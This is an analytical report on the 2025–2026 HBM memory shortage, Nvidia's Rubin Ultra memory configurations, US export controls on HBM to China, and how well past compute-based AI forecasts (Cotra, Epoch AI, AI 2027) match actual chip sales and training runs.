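TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash will make up 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The second figure seems too high. TrendForce also expects total capital spending to grow by 50% in 2027, so spending on everything except memory would fall by 9%, from $53 to $48 for every $100 of total spending in 2026. However, Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 75% in its next financial year, and most of the price of its GPUs is not memory. The two forecasts cover somewhat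 different customers, but they are hard to reconcile.

### What limited chip production in 2025

Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent $22 billion on components for their AI chips in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (Somala, 2026) reports that spending on HBM rose from about $12 billion to $32 billion, which is two-thirds of the total increase.

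| Component | Share of spending, early 2024 | Share of spending, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 52% (42–62%) | 63% (54–73%) |
| Packaging | 19% (12–27%) | 15% (9–22%) |
| Logic dies | 14% (10–20%) | 13% (9–19%) |
| Other parts | 15% (11–21%) | 10% (7–12%) |

Epoch AI calculated the ranges by setting one component's cost to one extreme and all the others to the opposite extreme. The two ranges for HBM overlap, but the errors are unlikely to combine that way, so the rise is probably real. Newer chips also carry more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB, about twice as much as the H200.

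HBM is a much smaller share of a GPU's price than of its component costs. Nvidia's gross margin was about 75% in the autumn of 2026, so its production costs were about a quarter of its revenue. If HBM is 63% of component costs, it makes up at most about 16% of the price of a GPU. If HBM doubled in price and Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, its GPUs would cost about 16% more. That is a modest setback when performance per dollar grows by 40 to 50% per year. The shortage does more harm if a developer can't get the chips at all.

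AI chips used more than 90% of HBM output in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how the limit on production shifted from packaging to HBM. Packaging is the step in which TSMC mounts logic dies and HBM stacks on an interposer. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's capacity for this step. TSMC then expanded, and the designers' share fell to 80–85%. By the second half of 2025, they were using nearly all the HBM that the three suppliers made.

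Logic dies were easier to get because the four companies used only about 11% of the world's most advanced logic wafers. The rest went into phones, computers and networking equipment, so an AI chip designer could get more wafers by outbidding other customers. HBM and advanced packaging had few other customers, so increasing the supply for AI chips required new production lines.

All three HBM suppliers had sold out, and customers offered to finance new production lines. This is stronger evidence of a shortage than AI chip designers' high share of HBM consumption, since they would buy nearly all the HBM even in a glut. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* also lists logic wafers among the three main bottlenecks and describes all three as tight since 2023.

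With more HBM, the four designers could have made more chips in late 2025, until they ran out of packaging capacity. If they were using 80–85% of that capacity, they could have made at most 18 to 25% more chips of the same kind. Epoch AI also expects advanced logic to become a tighter limit, because chips such as Rubin use the newer 3 nm process.

### Rubin Ultra: what Nvidia has confirmed

Nvidia announced Rubin Ultra in 2025 with 1 TB of HBM4E per GPU. The evidence for a smaller version comes mainly from news reports.

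| Date | Information | Status |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 1 TB of HBM4E in 16 stacks, with four compute dies | Announced by Nvidia |
| August 2026 | Samples with 192 GB and 256 GB, some with HBM4 or fewer stacks | Reported by The Information |
| September 2026 | Stacks of 8 dies instead of 12 | Reported |
| November 2026 | Launch in 2027 | Confirmed by Nvidia |

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* describes The Information's report and an earlier SemiAnalysis claim that Nvidia had delayed the rack for Rubin Ultra to 2028. Nvidia responded to the delay claim by saying its roadmap was intact, which doesn't establish how much memory the GPU will have. 권 (2026), in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*, adds that Nvidia had tested at least three samples and had not finalized the specification. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's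 first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, still placed Rubin Ultra in 2027 in November.

The reported capacities match simple combinations of stack count, dies per stack and die capacity, though Nvidia hasn't confirmed these layouts. One terabyte in 16 stacks is 64 GB per stack, or 16 dies of 4 GB. With 12 dies per stack, the total would be 768 GB, and with 8 it would be 512 GB. Cutting the stacks from 16 to 8 as well would bring it to 256 GB. The same layout with 3 GB HBM4 dies would give 192 GB. If the samples also have fewer compute dies than the four in the original design, the percentage cut in memory per compute die is smaller than the cut in total memory.

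In Wallstreetcn's *英伟达Rubin Ultra缩水*, SemiAnalysis explains the move to eight dies per stack by saying that inference depends more on the cost of bandwidth than on the cost of capacity. Going from 12 dies to 8 saves a third of the DRAM without reducing bandwidth, while going from 16 stacks to 8 would halve the bandwidth. At the same memory speed, a sample with eight HBM4 stacks would have no more bandwidth than the ordinary Rubin.

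Cost gives Nvidia another reason to use less memory. At TrendForce's forecast of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4, 1 TB would cost $24,000 to $44,000, 256 GB would cost $6,100 to $11,300, and 192 GB $4,600 to $8,400. The upper figure for 1 TB is about the price of a complete GB300 GPU. HBM4E would probably cost more than HBM4.

### More GPUs from the same memory

Suppose the fixed supply of HBM is enough for a million Rubin GPUs with 12-die stacks. With 8-die stacks, the same DRAM dies would supply 1.5 million GPUs, each with the same arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth as before. The table uses Rubin's specifications and Kimi K2.6 as the model.

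| | 12-die stacks | 8-die stacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 1 million | 1.5 million |
| HBM per GPU | 288 GB | 192 GB |
| Total HBM | 288 PB | 288 PB |
| Total memory bandwidth | 19.2 million TB/s | 28.8 million TB/s |
| Total dense 4-bit peak | 35 million PFLOP/s | 52.5 million PFLOP/s |
| Users with 128,000 tokens, per 72-GPU rack | 4,500 | 2,960 |
| Users with 128,000 tokens, in total | 62.5 million | 61.7 million |
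| Power for the GPUs, at 1,800 W each | 1.8 GW | 2.7 GW |

Training benefits most because it can use nearly all of the additional arithmetic. The 16 TB needed to train a trillion-parameter model would fill 84 of the GPUs with less memory, instead of 56 of the original ones, but that is still a tiny part of a large cluster.

Short requests benefit too. With 8,000 input tokens, each user's cache takes about 0.3 GB, so a rack of the smaller GPUs has enough memory for about 44,000 users. The rack would reach its compute limit long before it served that many. If GPUs were the only limit, 50% more of them could serve about 50% more requests.

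For long contexts, the total number of users hardly changes because total memory is the same. But serving each user now takes 50% more GPUs and more electricity. A data centre with a fixed power supply can't add those GPUs, so it loses about a third of its long-context users. Coding agents are affected most because their histories are long.

The loss is larger in small systems, because each system needs its own copy of the model's weights. A server with eight 288 GB GPUs has room for about 400 long-context users, compared with 230 if each GPU has 192 GB. With 1.5 times as many servers, there would still be room for 14% fewer users in total. Li (2026, *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*) notes that less memory could make cloud companies reconsider how many GPUs they need for large models.

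The 50% gain is an upper limit, because the extra GPUs need logic dies, packaging and power as well as memory. To secure more of these parts, Nvidia announced agreements in November with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics for more substrates, the boards on which chip packages sit (NVIDIA, 2026). If logic or power is the tighter limit, smaller stacks save money on memory but allow few additional GPUs.

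### Export controls and Chinese memory

US export controls, as well as factory capacity, limit China's supply of HBM. On 2 December 2024, the US government restricted sales of HBM to China. The rule covers any stack with more than 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre. An HBM3E stack has about 10, and even HBM from several generations earlier is over the limit. The rule also covers memory that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea, because their factories use American technology.

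Chinese customers stocked up before the rule took effect. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped them 7 million HBM stacks in December 2024 alone, for about $1.4 billion. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses eight stacks, so 7 million would be enough for 875,000 chips. Each chip has about 0.8 times the 16-bit speed of an H100, so together they would have the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. The 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 GPUs that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 have the computing power of about 8.5 million H100s.

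China's stockpile of old memory will run out, so it needs its own supply. CXMT, the country's largest DRAM maker, was working on HBM3 in 2025, two generations behind HBM4. US rules also restrict its access to advanced manufacturing equipment. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that CXMT could make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, or about 200,000 H100-equivalents. SemiAnalysis concluded that HBM would limit Huawei's production more than logic dies would. CXMT's actual output could differ a lot from this forecast.

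In the same month, Huawei announced that it had developed its own HBM but did not say who would make the DRAM dies. The company planned two versions of its next chip.

| Chip | Planned for | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, with imported memory | sold in 2025 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR, with Huawei's memory | early 2026 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT, with Huawei's memory | late 2026 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
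| Nvidia Rubin, for comparison | 2026 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s |

The 950PR has only half the bandwidth of the older chip, but Huawei designed it for recommendation systems and prefill, where bandwidth matters less. The 950DT is for decode and training, and even at its planned speed it would have about a fifth of Rubin's bandwidth. Huawei can partly make up for this by linking more chips, but that takes more power and HBM.

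HBM can also reach China inside finished GPUs, because the December 2024 rule covers separate stacks and other rules cover complete chips. A January 2026 rule lets the US government approve sales of chips with a bit-operations score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 TB/s. The H200 qualifies, with a score of about 15,800 and bandwidth of 4.8 TB/s, while the GB200 exceeds both limits.

The same rule caps exports of the H200 to China at half of the chip's cumulative US sales. This could allow up to 1 million of them, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Epoch AI. These would contain 6 million HBM stacks and provide a million H100-equivalents, about five times what CXMT's memory could support in a year, based on SemiAnalysis's estimate. Actual sales may be much lower, because China's government has at times discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips. In the short run, US and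 Chinese government decisions about finished GPUs could still change China's computing capacity more than CXMT's progress does.

The controls also left more of the world's HBM available to American chip designers when Chinese demand collapsed in early 2025. Epoch AI attributes the jump in these companies' share of HBM consumption to this extra supply and to their own rapidly growing demand.

### How long the shortage could last

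The manufacturers expect a long shortage. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said in July that 2027 would be the worst year of the shortage (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). Samsung also expects 2027 to be worse than 2026 and the shortage to last through 2028 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). In October, both companies blamed complex manufacturing for the slow growth in supply (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*).

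These companies have an interest in persuading customers to sign long contracts, and Samsung is moving 60–70% of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements. But some buyers act as if they believe the warnings. On its November earnings call, Nvidia put its purchase commitments at $390 billion and said its supply agreements run to the end of the decade. It also reported that customers were renewing long-term rentals of H100-generation GPUs at up to twice the original price. Old chips normally get cheaper to rent, so the increase is strong evidence that computing power was scarce, though not that memory was the only cause. The bank UBS, which doesn't sell memory, expects DRAM to stay short until at least the second quarter of 2028.

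Other forecasters expect the shortage to ease much sooner. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes investors' fears that record spending on data centres will end in oversupply. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak, despite record profits. China's manufacturers are also expanding, and EconoTimes reports that most of their planned capacity should be available within two years. CXMT could relieve the shortage without mastering HBM, because more ordinary DRAM from China would let the other manufacturers use more of their wafers for HBM.

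Some of the demand may also be temporary. According to TrendForce, PC makers kept buying memory in late 2026 despite weak sales because they expected supply to be tighter in 2027. Such stockpiling worsens a shortage at first, then adds to a glut when companies use up their stocks instead of buying more.

The memory market will probably stay tight through 2027. Little new capacity can start before then, and even the more optimistic forecasts show stable prices, not falling ones. The manufacturers' prediction that the shortage will last until 2030 is much less certain, because it depends on AI spending growing for four more years. The Bank of Korea estimates that spending cuts by American technology companies could reduce South Korea's exports by up to $100 billion compared with earlier forecasts.

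How the shortage ends matters to AI developers. If new factories end it, chip designers can put more memory in each GPU and sell more GPUs. If cloud companies end it by cutting their spending, memory will get cheaper, but the world's computing capacity will grow more slowly.

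## Published forecasts: from hardware trends to AI capabilities

Forecasts of AI capabilities often start with hardware. The forecaster estimates how much compute developers will be able to buy, how much of it they will use for their largest training run, and what a model trained with that much compute could do. Three well-known forecasts, from 2020, 2024 and 2025, are now old enough to compare with events. Their hardware estimates have held up well so far, but the step from compute to capabilities is much less certain.

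### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a draft report on when developers would be able to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect as large as the Industrial Revolution's. She used biology to estimate how much compute the training would take. Her starting points ranged from about 10²⁴ FLOP, the computation a human brain does while growing up, to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, the computation done by all animal brains in evolutionary history.

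She then estimated how large a training run developers could afford each year. She assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every 2.5 years, or grow 32% per year. She expected the budget for the largest run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years after that. She also expected better algorithms to gradually reduce the compute needed. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050.

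Her assumptions imply a largest run of 4 × 10¹⁷ × 1 billion, or 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in 2025. The actual largest run was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶. For 2026, they imply about 7.5 × 10²⁶, compared with the nearly 10²⁷ FLOP reported for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Cotra's price assumption was also close. It implied that a dollar would buy 3 to 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by September 2024. An H100 rented at that month's price of $3.50 per hour and run at 40% utilisation did about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Chips improved by 40 to 50% per year, faster than she assumed, but renters don't always get the benefit. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026 because computing power was scarce.

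Cotra's assumptions become much more cautious after 2025, when changes in spending and price together increase the compute used in the largest training run by a factor of only 1.9 per year. They imply about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest run in 2030.

The weak part of the forecast is its estimate of the compute needed, for which Cotra's starting points differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. In 2022, she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. Most of her reasons concerned what AI would have to do to be transformative and how hard it would be to train, rather than hardware. Critics, including the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, objected that the computation evolution or a brain needed is a poor guide to what an engineered system will need. The accuracy of her hardware forecast doesn't resolve that objection.

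### Epoch AI's limits to scaling through 2030

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) examined whether power, chips, training data or latency would stop the growth in training compute before 2030. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold per year. The study concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade.

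The study forecast that packaging and HBM would limit chip production, and that AI GPU production would grow by 30 to 100% a year. Its central estimate was that 100 million H100-equivalents (each with the computing power of one H100) could be available for training in 2030, with a range of 20 to 400 million. Running 100 million H100s for nine months at 40% utilisation gives about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so chips would allow a larger run than 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and power was the tighter limit.

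The largest training runs followed the trend of fourfold growth a year until 2025. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2023, and growth at that rate gives 5 × 10²⁶ by mid-2025, the same as Grok 4's training compute. The trend would have reached about 2 × 10²⁷ by mid-2026, twice the figure reported for GPT-6 Astra. Developers rarely publish these numbers, so a larger run may exist.

The study also correctly identified the components that would limit production, which were packaging at first and HBM by late 2025. Growth in the number of chips also seems to be within the study's range. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that performance per chip in the leading systems improved 1.6-fold per year. If that still holds, the recent 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power sold means about 56% more chips each year.

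The world already has enough chips for the run the study described. Buyers had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which together would take a little over nine months to do 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at 40% utilisation. For a single developer to do the run, it would need to control about 21 million by early 2030. OpenAI had 1.7 million at the end of 2025, so its fleet would have to grow 1.8-fold per year if it used every chip for the run, or 2.6-fold if it used a fifth of them. The fleet has recently grown fourfold per year.

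Fitting that many chips on one site is harder. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In its list of planned sites, the largest grows from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, doubling every ten months. Developers may still announce larger sites for 2027, so the slowdown could disappear. Even at the slower pace, one site would have 21 million H100-equivalents by about early 2030. A training run of this size would also be ten times the size at which data movement begins to slow dense training on H100s, so developers would need larger batches or faster links.

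The study's estimate of what developers could do therefore looks realistic, but the study left open whether they will want to pay for such a run.

### The compute forecast behind AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over most AI research during 2027 and soon becomes far more capable than people. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* estimated the hardware for the scenario from chip production, planned GPUs and a 1.35-fold improvement in chip efficiency per year.

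The table compares its figures with Epoch AI's estimates of chips sold. The 2026 and 2027 values in the last column are projections based on yearly sales growing 2.5-fold.

| End of year | AI 2027's forecast, million H100-equivalents | Sold by then, million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 | about 7 |
| 2025 | 18 | about 20 |
| 2026 | 40 | 53 (projected) |
| 2027 | 100 | 137 (projected) |

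The forecast for 2025 was accurate to within about 10%, but chips take time to install. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. The forecast for data-centre power in 2025 was 15 GW. This agrees fairly well with Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which gives more than 10 GW for the chips alone, before servers and cooling.

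Growth has been faster than the forecast, partly because companies have spent more. AI 2027 predicted data-centre spending of $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI reported in May that investment would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026.

By one measure, individual chips have improved less than forecast. The forecast for the Rubin generation was 6,000 trillion FLOP/s, but Rubin's dense 16-bit peak is 4,000 trillion. The H100-equivalent has also become an ambiguous unit, because one Rubin equals about 4 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic and almost 9 in 8-bit. As a result, 100 million H100-equivalents could mean 25 million Rubins or 11 million. The choice of format hardly mattered for 2025, because the GB200 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 in both, but it could affect whether the forecast for 2027 is judged correct.

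AI 2027 forecast that the leading company would have 15 to 20% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027. OpenAI had about 10 to 15% at the end of 2025 and was growing faster than the industry, so this forecast is plausible too.

Forecast dates for automated research depend much less on these hardware numbers. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new model that predicted fully automated coding about three years later than its earlier model had, mainly because its estimate of the speedup from AI tools before that point was lower. The predicted date moved later even though chip production was ahead of the forecast at the time.

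### Chips sold each quarter and chips in use

Epoch AI's growth rates of about sixfold in 2023 and 2.5-fold per year since 2024 are for the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter. They are not growth rates for the installed stock, which also includes chips sold in earlier quarters.

Epoch AI earlier estimated that total available computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold per year since 2022, doubling every seven months. Emberson says in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the fit used quarterly sales. The two rates therefore measure the same thing over different periods, and the higher one includes the 2023 jump.

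The quarterly data also cover more companies from 2024 onward, when they add AMD, Huawei and Amazon to Nvidia and Google. Epoch AI's estimates for all the chips listed total about 117,000 H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2023 and 925,000 a year later, an eightfold increase. For Nvidia and Google alone, the increase is 5.9-fold, in line with the sixfold figure. If the long-run fit used the unadjusted totals, the added companies would have made growth look somewhat faster.

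Sales have since grown much larger. In the third quarter of 2024, the listed companies together sold about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Two years later, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents in a single quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

The stock grew threefold in 2025, and the capacity added that year was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. If sales grow 2.5-fold per year from now on, the stock will grow about 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027, and its growth will then slow towards 2.5-fold. Chips more than four years old would make up less than 3% of the total, so these figures barely depend on whether their owners still use them.

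Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant. The data ended in July 2026, before Nvidia had recorded any sales of Rubin, so a pause between chip generations could explain the apparent slowdown.

Most of the growth in computing power sold comes from spending. Investment by the largest cloud companies has been growing by about 70% per year, and performance per dollar by 49%. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives 2.5, which matches the annual growth in computing power sold. If spending stopped growing, better performance per dollar would still increase the computing power sold by about half each year.

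### What makes training runs grow

Epoch AI's trend for the largest training runs since 2020 is about fivefold growth per year, with a range of four- to sixfold. For one developer, this growth is the product of five factors:

growth = spending × performance per dollar × share given to one run × training time × utilisation

Developers publish little about how they divide their chips, so the share in the table is what remains after accounting for the other factors.

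| Factor | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| The developer's spending on compute | 3–4 |
| Performance per dollar | 1.4–1.5 |
| Share of compute given to one run | 0.6–0.85 |
| Training time | 1.4 |
| Utilisation | about 1 |
| **Compute in the largest run** | **about 5** |

The spending figures are for OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI puts spending growth at threefold per year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Published utilisation figures range from about 20% to 50%, with no clear upward trend.

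The falling share makes sense because companies now need more compute for other things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research, and that research took a larger share in 2024. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP over three months at 40% utilisation takes about 320,000 H100s, or 18% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A developer could therefore make its largest run about five times larger without buying more chips, if it stopped serving users and running experiments for three months.

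Supercomputer data provide a partial check on the fivefold yearly trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* attributes the growth of the leading systems to 1.6 times as many chips each year and 1.6 times the performance per chip. With 1.4-fold growth in training time, this gives 3.6-fold growth per year, which is below the trend. Training across several sites and gaps in the data could each account for part of the difference. The data cover only 10 to 20% of AI supercomputer capacity.

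Two of the factors will soon stop contributing to growth. Training times are approaching a practical maximum of about nine months, which they may reach in 2027. After that, growth would fall from 5-fold to 3.6-fold per year even if nothing else changed.

The leading AI companies' compute also can't grow faster than the world total forever. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share started at 20% and grew by a third each year, it would reach about 40% in 2.5 years and about 80% in five.

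From then on, their growth depends on total chip production. If compute grows fourfold each year and performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold, spending must grow 2.7-fold each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would exceed $7 trillion in 2029, more than the GDP of any country except the United States and China. Epoch AI concludes that this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Otherwise, compute would grow more slowly, though progress would not necessarily stop.

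### When a small difference in growth matters

Small differences between growth rates compound over several years. Computing power that grows 2.5-fold per year increases 39-fold in four years, while computing power that grows 3.3-fold per year increases 119-fold. A forecaster who chooses the higher rate therefore expects about three times as much compute after four years.

In terms of dates, the difference is smaller. At the slower rate, tripling takes

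ln(3.04) / ln(2.5) = 1.2 years

so whatever the faster forecast expects after four years happens after 5.2. For a company planning a data centre, three times too much capacity is a disaster. For someone estimating when AI will reach a certain ability, 1.2 years is a modest error compared with the rest of the estimate.

### From compute to prediction error

Scaling laws give the most precise link between compute and model quality. They predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. The Chinchilla paper fitted the formula

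loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. If a developer divides compute in the best way between parameters and tokens, the rest of the loss falls in proportion to compute to the power of −0.15. Tripling the compute reduces that part by about 15%, and a tenfold increase reduces it by about 30%.

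The formula works well for planning a training run, but a forecaster can't use it to predict which tasks the model will be able to do. A small drop in average loss can come with a large improvement in one skill and none in another. The formula also describes only the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning on problems can make a model much better at mathematics or programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

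### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Forecasters can also measure capabilities directly, with benchmarks. A single benchmark stops being useful once most new models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale to get around this. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve that relates a model's position on the scale to its expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (m − d)))

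Here m is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores rise. Models tested on different sets of benchmarks can be compared as long as some benchmarks overlap.

One reader discussing *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* prefers the index to METR's time horizons, which measure the tasks AI can complete by how long they take people. The ECI uses more data and more varied tasks. However, a point on its scale has no obvious meaning, whereas anyone can understand a task that takes a person eight hours.

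A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do a job. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own staff. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met its standard for employees, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

Tech Jack Solutions reports that Epoch AI found the best models improved by about 8.2 points per year until early 2024 and 15.5 points per year afterward. Training compute didn't accelerate in the same way. If fivefold growth in compute a year explained all of the improvement, a tenfold increase would have raised scores by about 12 points in the earlier period and 22 points in the later one, almost twice as much.

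Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems is a likely cause, since developers began to use it heavily at about that time. But Tech Jack Solutions presents this explanation as an inference, and a change in the mix of benchmarks could also affect the slope. Either way, a forecaster in 2023 who knew all future chip sales would still have missed the acceleration.

### Algorithmic progress and experiments

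Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates, from about 200 language model evaluations between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At the central estimate, algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2.8 per year, which is faster than the growth in chip sales.

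The effects of algorithms and compute are hard to separate, however. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested important innovations one at a time in small models. Together with results from other papers, these tests accounted for less than 100-fold of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over the period. Much of the rest came from methods that help more as training runs get larger, such as the transformer, the design behind current language models. Those methods would have saved less compute if training runs had grown more slowly.

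Compute also affects algorithms through experiments, because researchers usually test an idea by training many smaller models before they use it in a large one. *Epoch AI's Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went neither to serving users nor to the training runs for its released models. Epoch AI found that most of the compute for research and development went to experiments and other research, and that other AI companies show the same pattern.

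A forecast of the largest training run therefore leaves out much of hardware's effect on AI progress. If chip supply slows, developers will have to choose between larger runs and more experiments, and algorithmic progress may slow too. AI could counter this slowdown by helping researchers choose better experiments and learn more from each one. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently been doubling about every month. How much this speeds up research depends on whether people's time or compute is scarcer, and the spending figure alone is not enough to tell which.

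### How much of the uncertainty is hardware

The table compares the main uncertainties. The first four rows show the ratio of a high to a low estimate of the effect after four years, and the last row shows the range of Cotra's starting points.

| Source of uncertainty | High estimate ÷ low estimate |
|---|---|
| Performance per dollar grows 50% or 40% per year | 1.3 |
| Chip sales grow 3.3-fold or 2.5-fold per year | 3 |
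| Spending grows 70% per year or stops growing | 8 |
| Algorithms halve the compute needed every 5 or every 14 months | 70 |
| Compute needed for transformative AI | 10¹⁷ |

The ranges are not equally likely to contain the true value. The range for algorithms is a statistical interval, while each hardware range runs between two rates chosen as plausible. Cotra also gave some of her starting points much more weight than others, so the last row overstates her uncertainty. The differences between the ranges are still large enough to show which inputs add the most uncertainty.

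Chip engineering is the most predictable part of these forecasts. If compute grows 2.5-fold per year, the difference between 40% and 50% annual growth in performance per dollar shifts a four-year forecast by about four months. Spending matters much more, because investors could lose confidence, or AI revenue could keep rising and pay for even faster growth. Algorithms matter more than any hardware factor in the table, and the amount of compute needed for a particular ability is the least certain factor.

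Hardware and spending trends are useful for forecasting how much compute the largest AI developer will have in 2028, but they are only weak evidence of when AI will be able to do a researcher's job.

### Is FLOP/s still the right measure?

In 2026, some researchers who study how governments could regulate AI through chips argued that peak FLOP/s and memory bandwidth are becoming poor measures of computing power. They wanted forecasters to track each kind of chip separately, including its memory, its connections to other chips and its performance on real workloads.

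They argue that peak speed overstates what developers get. Real workloads use between about a tenth and a half of it, and better software can raise that share without more chips, a gain that a forecast counting only chips would miss.

The comparison also fails for new kinds of chips. Counts of HBM bandwidth leave out Groq's and Cerebras' chips. Similarly, the 6.5 TB/s limit in US export rules covers only bandwidth to DRAM, so the 150 TB/s of on-chip bandwidth in a Groq 3 LPU doesn't count toward it.

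AI may also change how quickly new chip designs appear. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in 2026 that moving the company's library of basic circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months, and that an AI tool now does it overnight on one GPU. If designing specialised chips becomes this much cheaper, past GPU trends will be less useful for forecasting.

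In inference measurements by Patel and colleagues, the newer racks' advantage over the H100 was far larger than the 2.5-fold difference in FLOP/s. They measured a 100-fold advantage, but part of it came from using 4-bit numbers on the new chips and 8-bit numbers on the old ones. With 8-bit numbers on both, the largest advantage was 65-fold.

One critic agreed that FLOP/s has problems but argued that the proposed separate models for every kind of chip would take more work than a small research group can manage, and asked who would use them. The critic instead wanted a better universal measure, one that counts how much information a chip's operations produce. Operations on long numbers would count for more than operations on short ones, and multiplying by a known zero would count for nothing. This would make unusual chips comparable, but it can't be calculated from a specification sheet alone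 because the result depends on the data a program processes.

The new chips matter little so far for total computing power. OpenAI's contract with Cerebras would provide enough power for at most 30,000 CS-3 wafers by 2028. Those wafers would equal about 470,000 H100s in peak dense 16-bit performance, or 2% of the world's total at the end of 2025. Their memory bandwidth would be nine times that of all the HBM in AI chips shipped since 2022. That doesn't mean they could serve nine times as many users, so including SRAM bandwidth would make bandwidth totals less useful.

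Those who proposed the finer tracking also expect GPUs to remain dominant until 2028, so extrapolating GPU trends shouldn't cause large errors before then. The record of the three forecasts also suggests this, since they were based on little more than peak FLOP/s, dollars and an assumed utilisation, and still came close on the size of training runs and the number of chips.

FLOP/s and utilisation are still adequate for forecasting large training runs, because arithmetic is usually the limit. Forecasts for serving and reinforcement learning, where decode takes much of the time, need memory capacity, memory bandwidth and the number of chips that work together. An index like Epoch AI's combines these, but its result holds only for the workload it models. The ranking of existing chips can change if agents start to use much longer histories or a new kind of attention shrinks the KV cache. Publishing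 measured throughput for a few fixed workloads alongside FLOP/s would show most of these changes without a separate model for every design.
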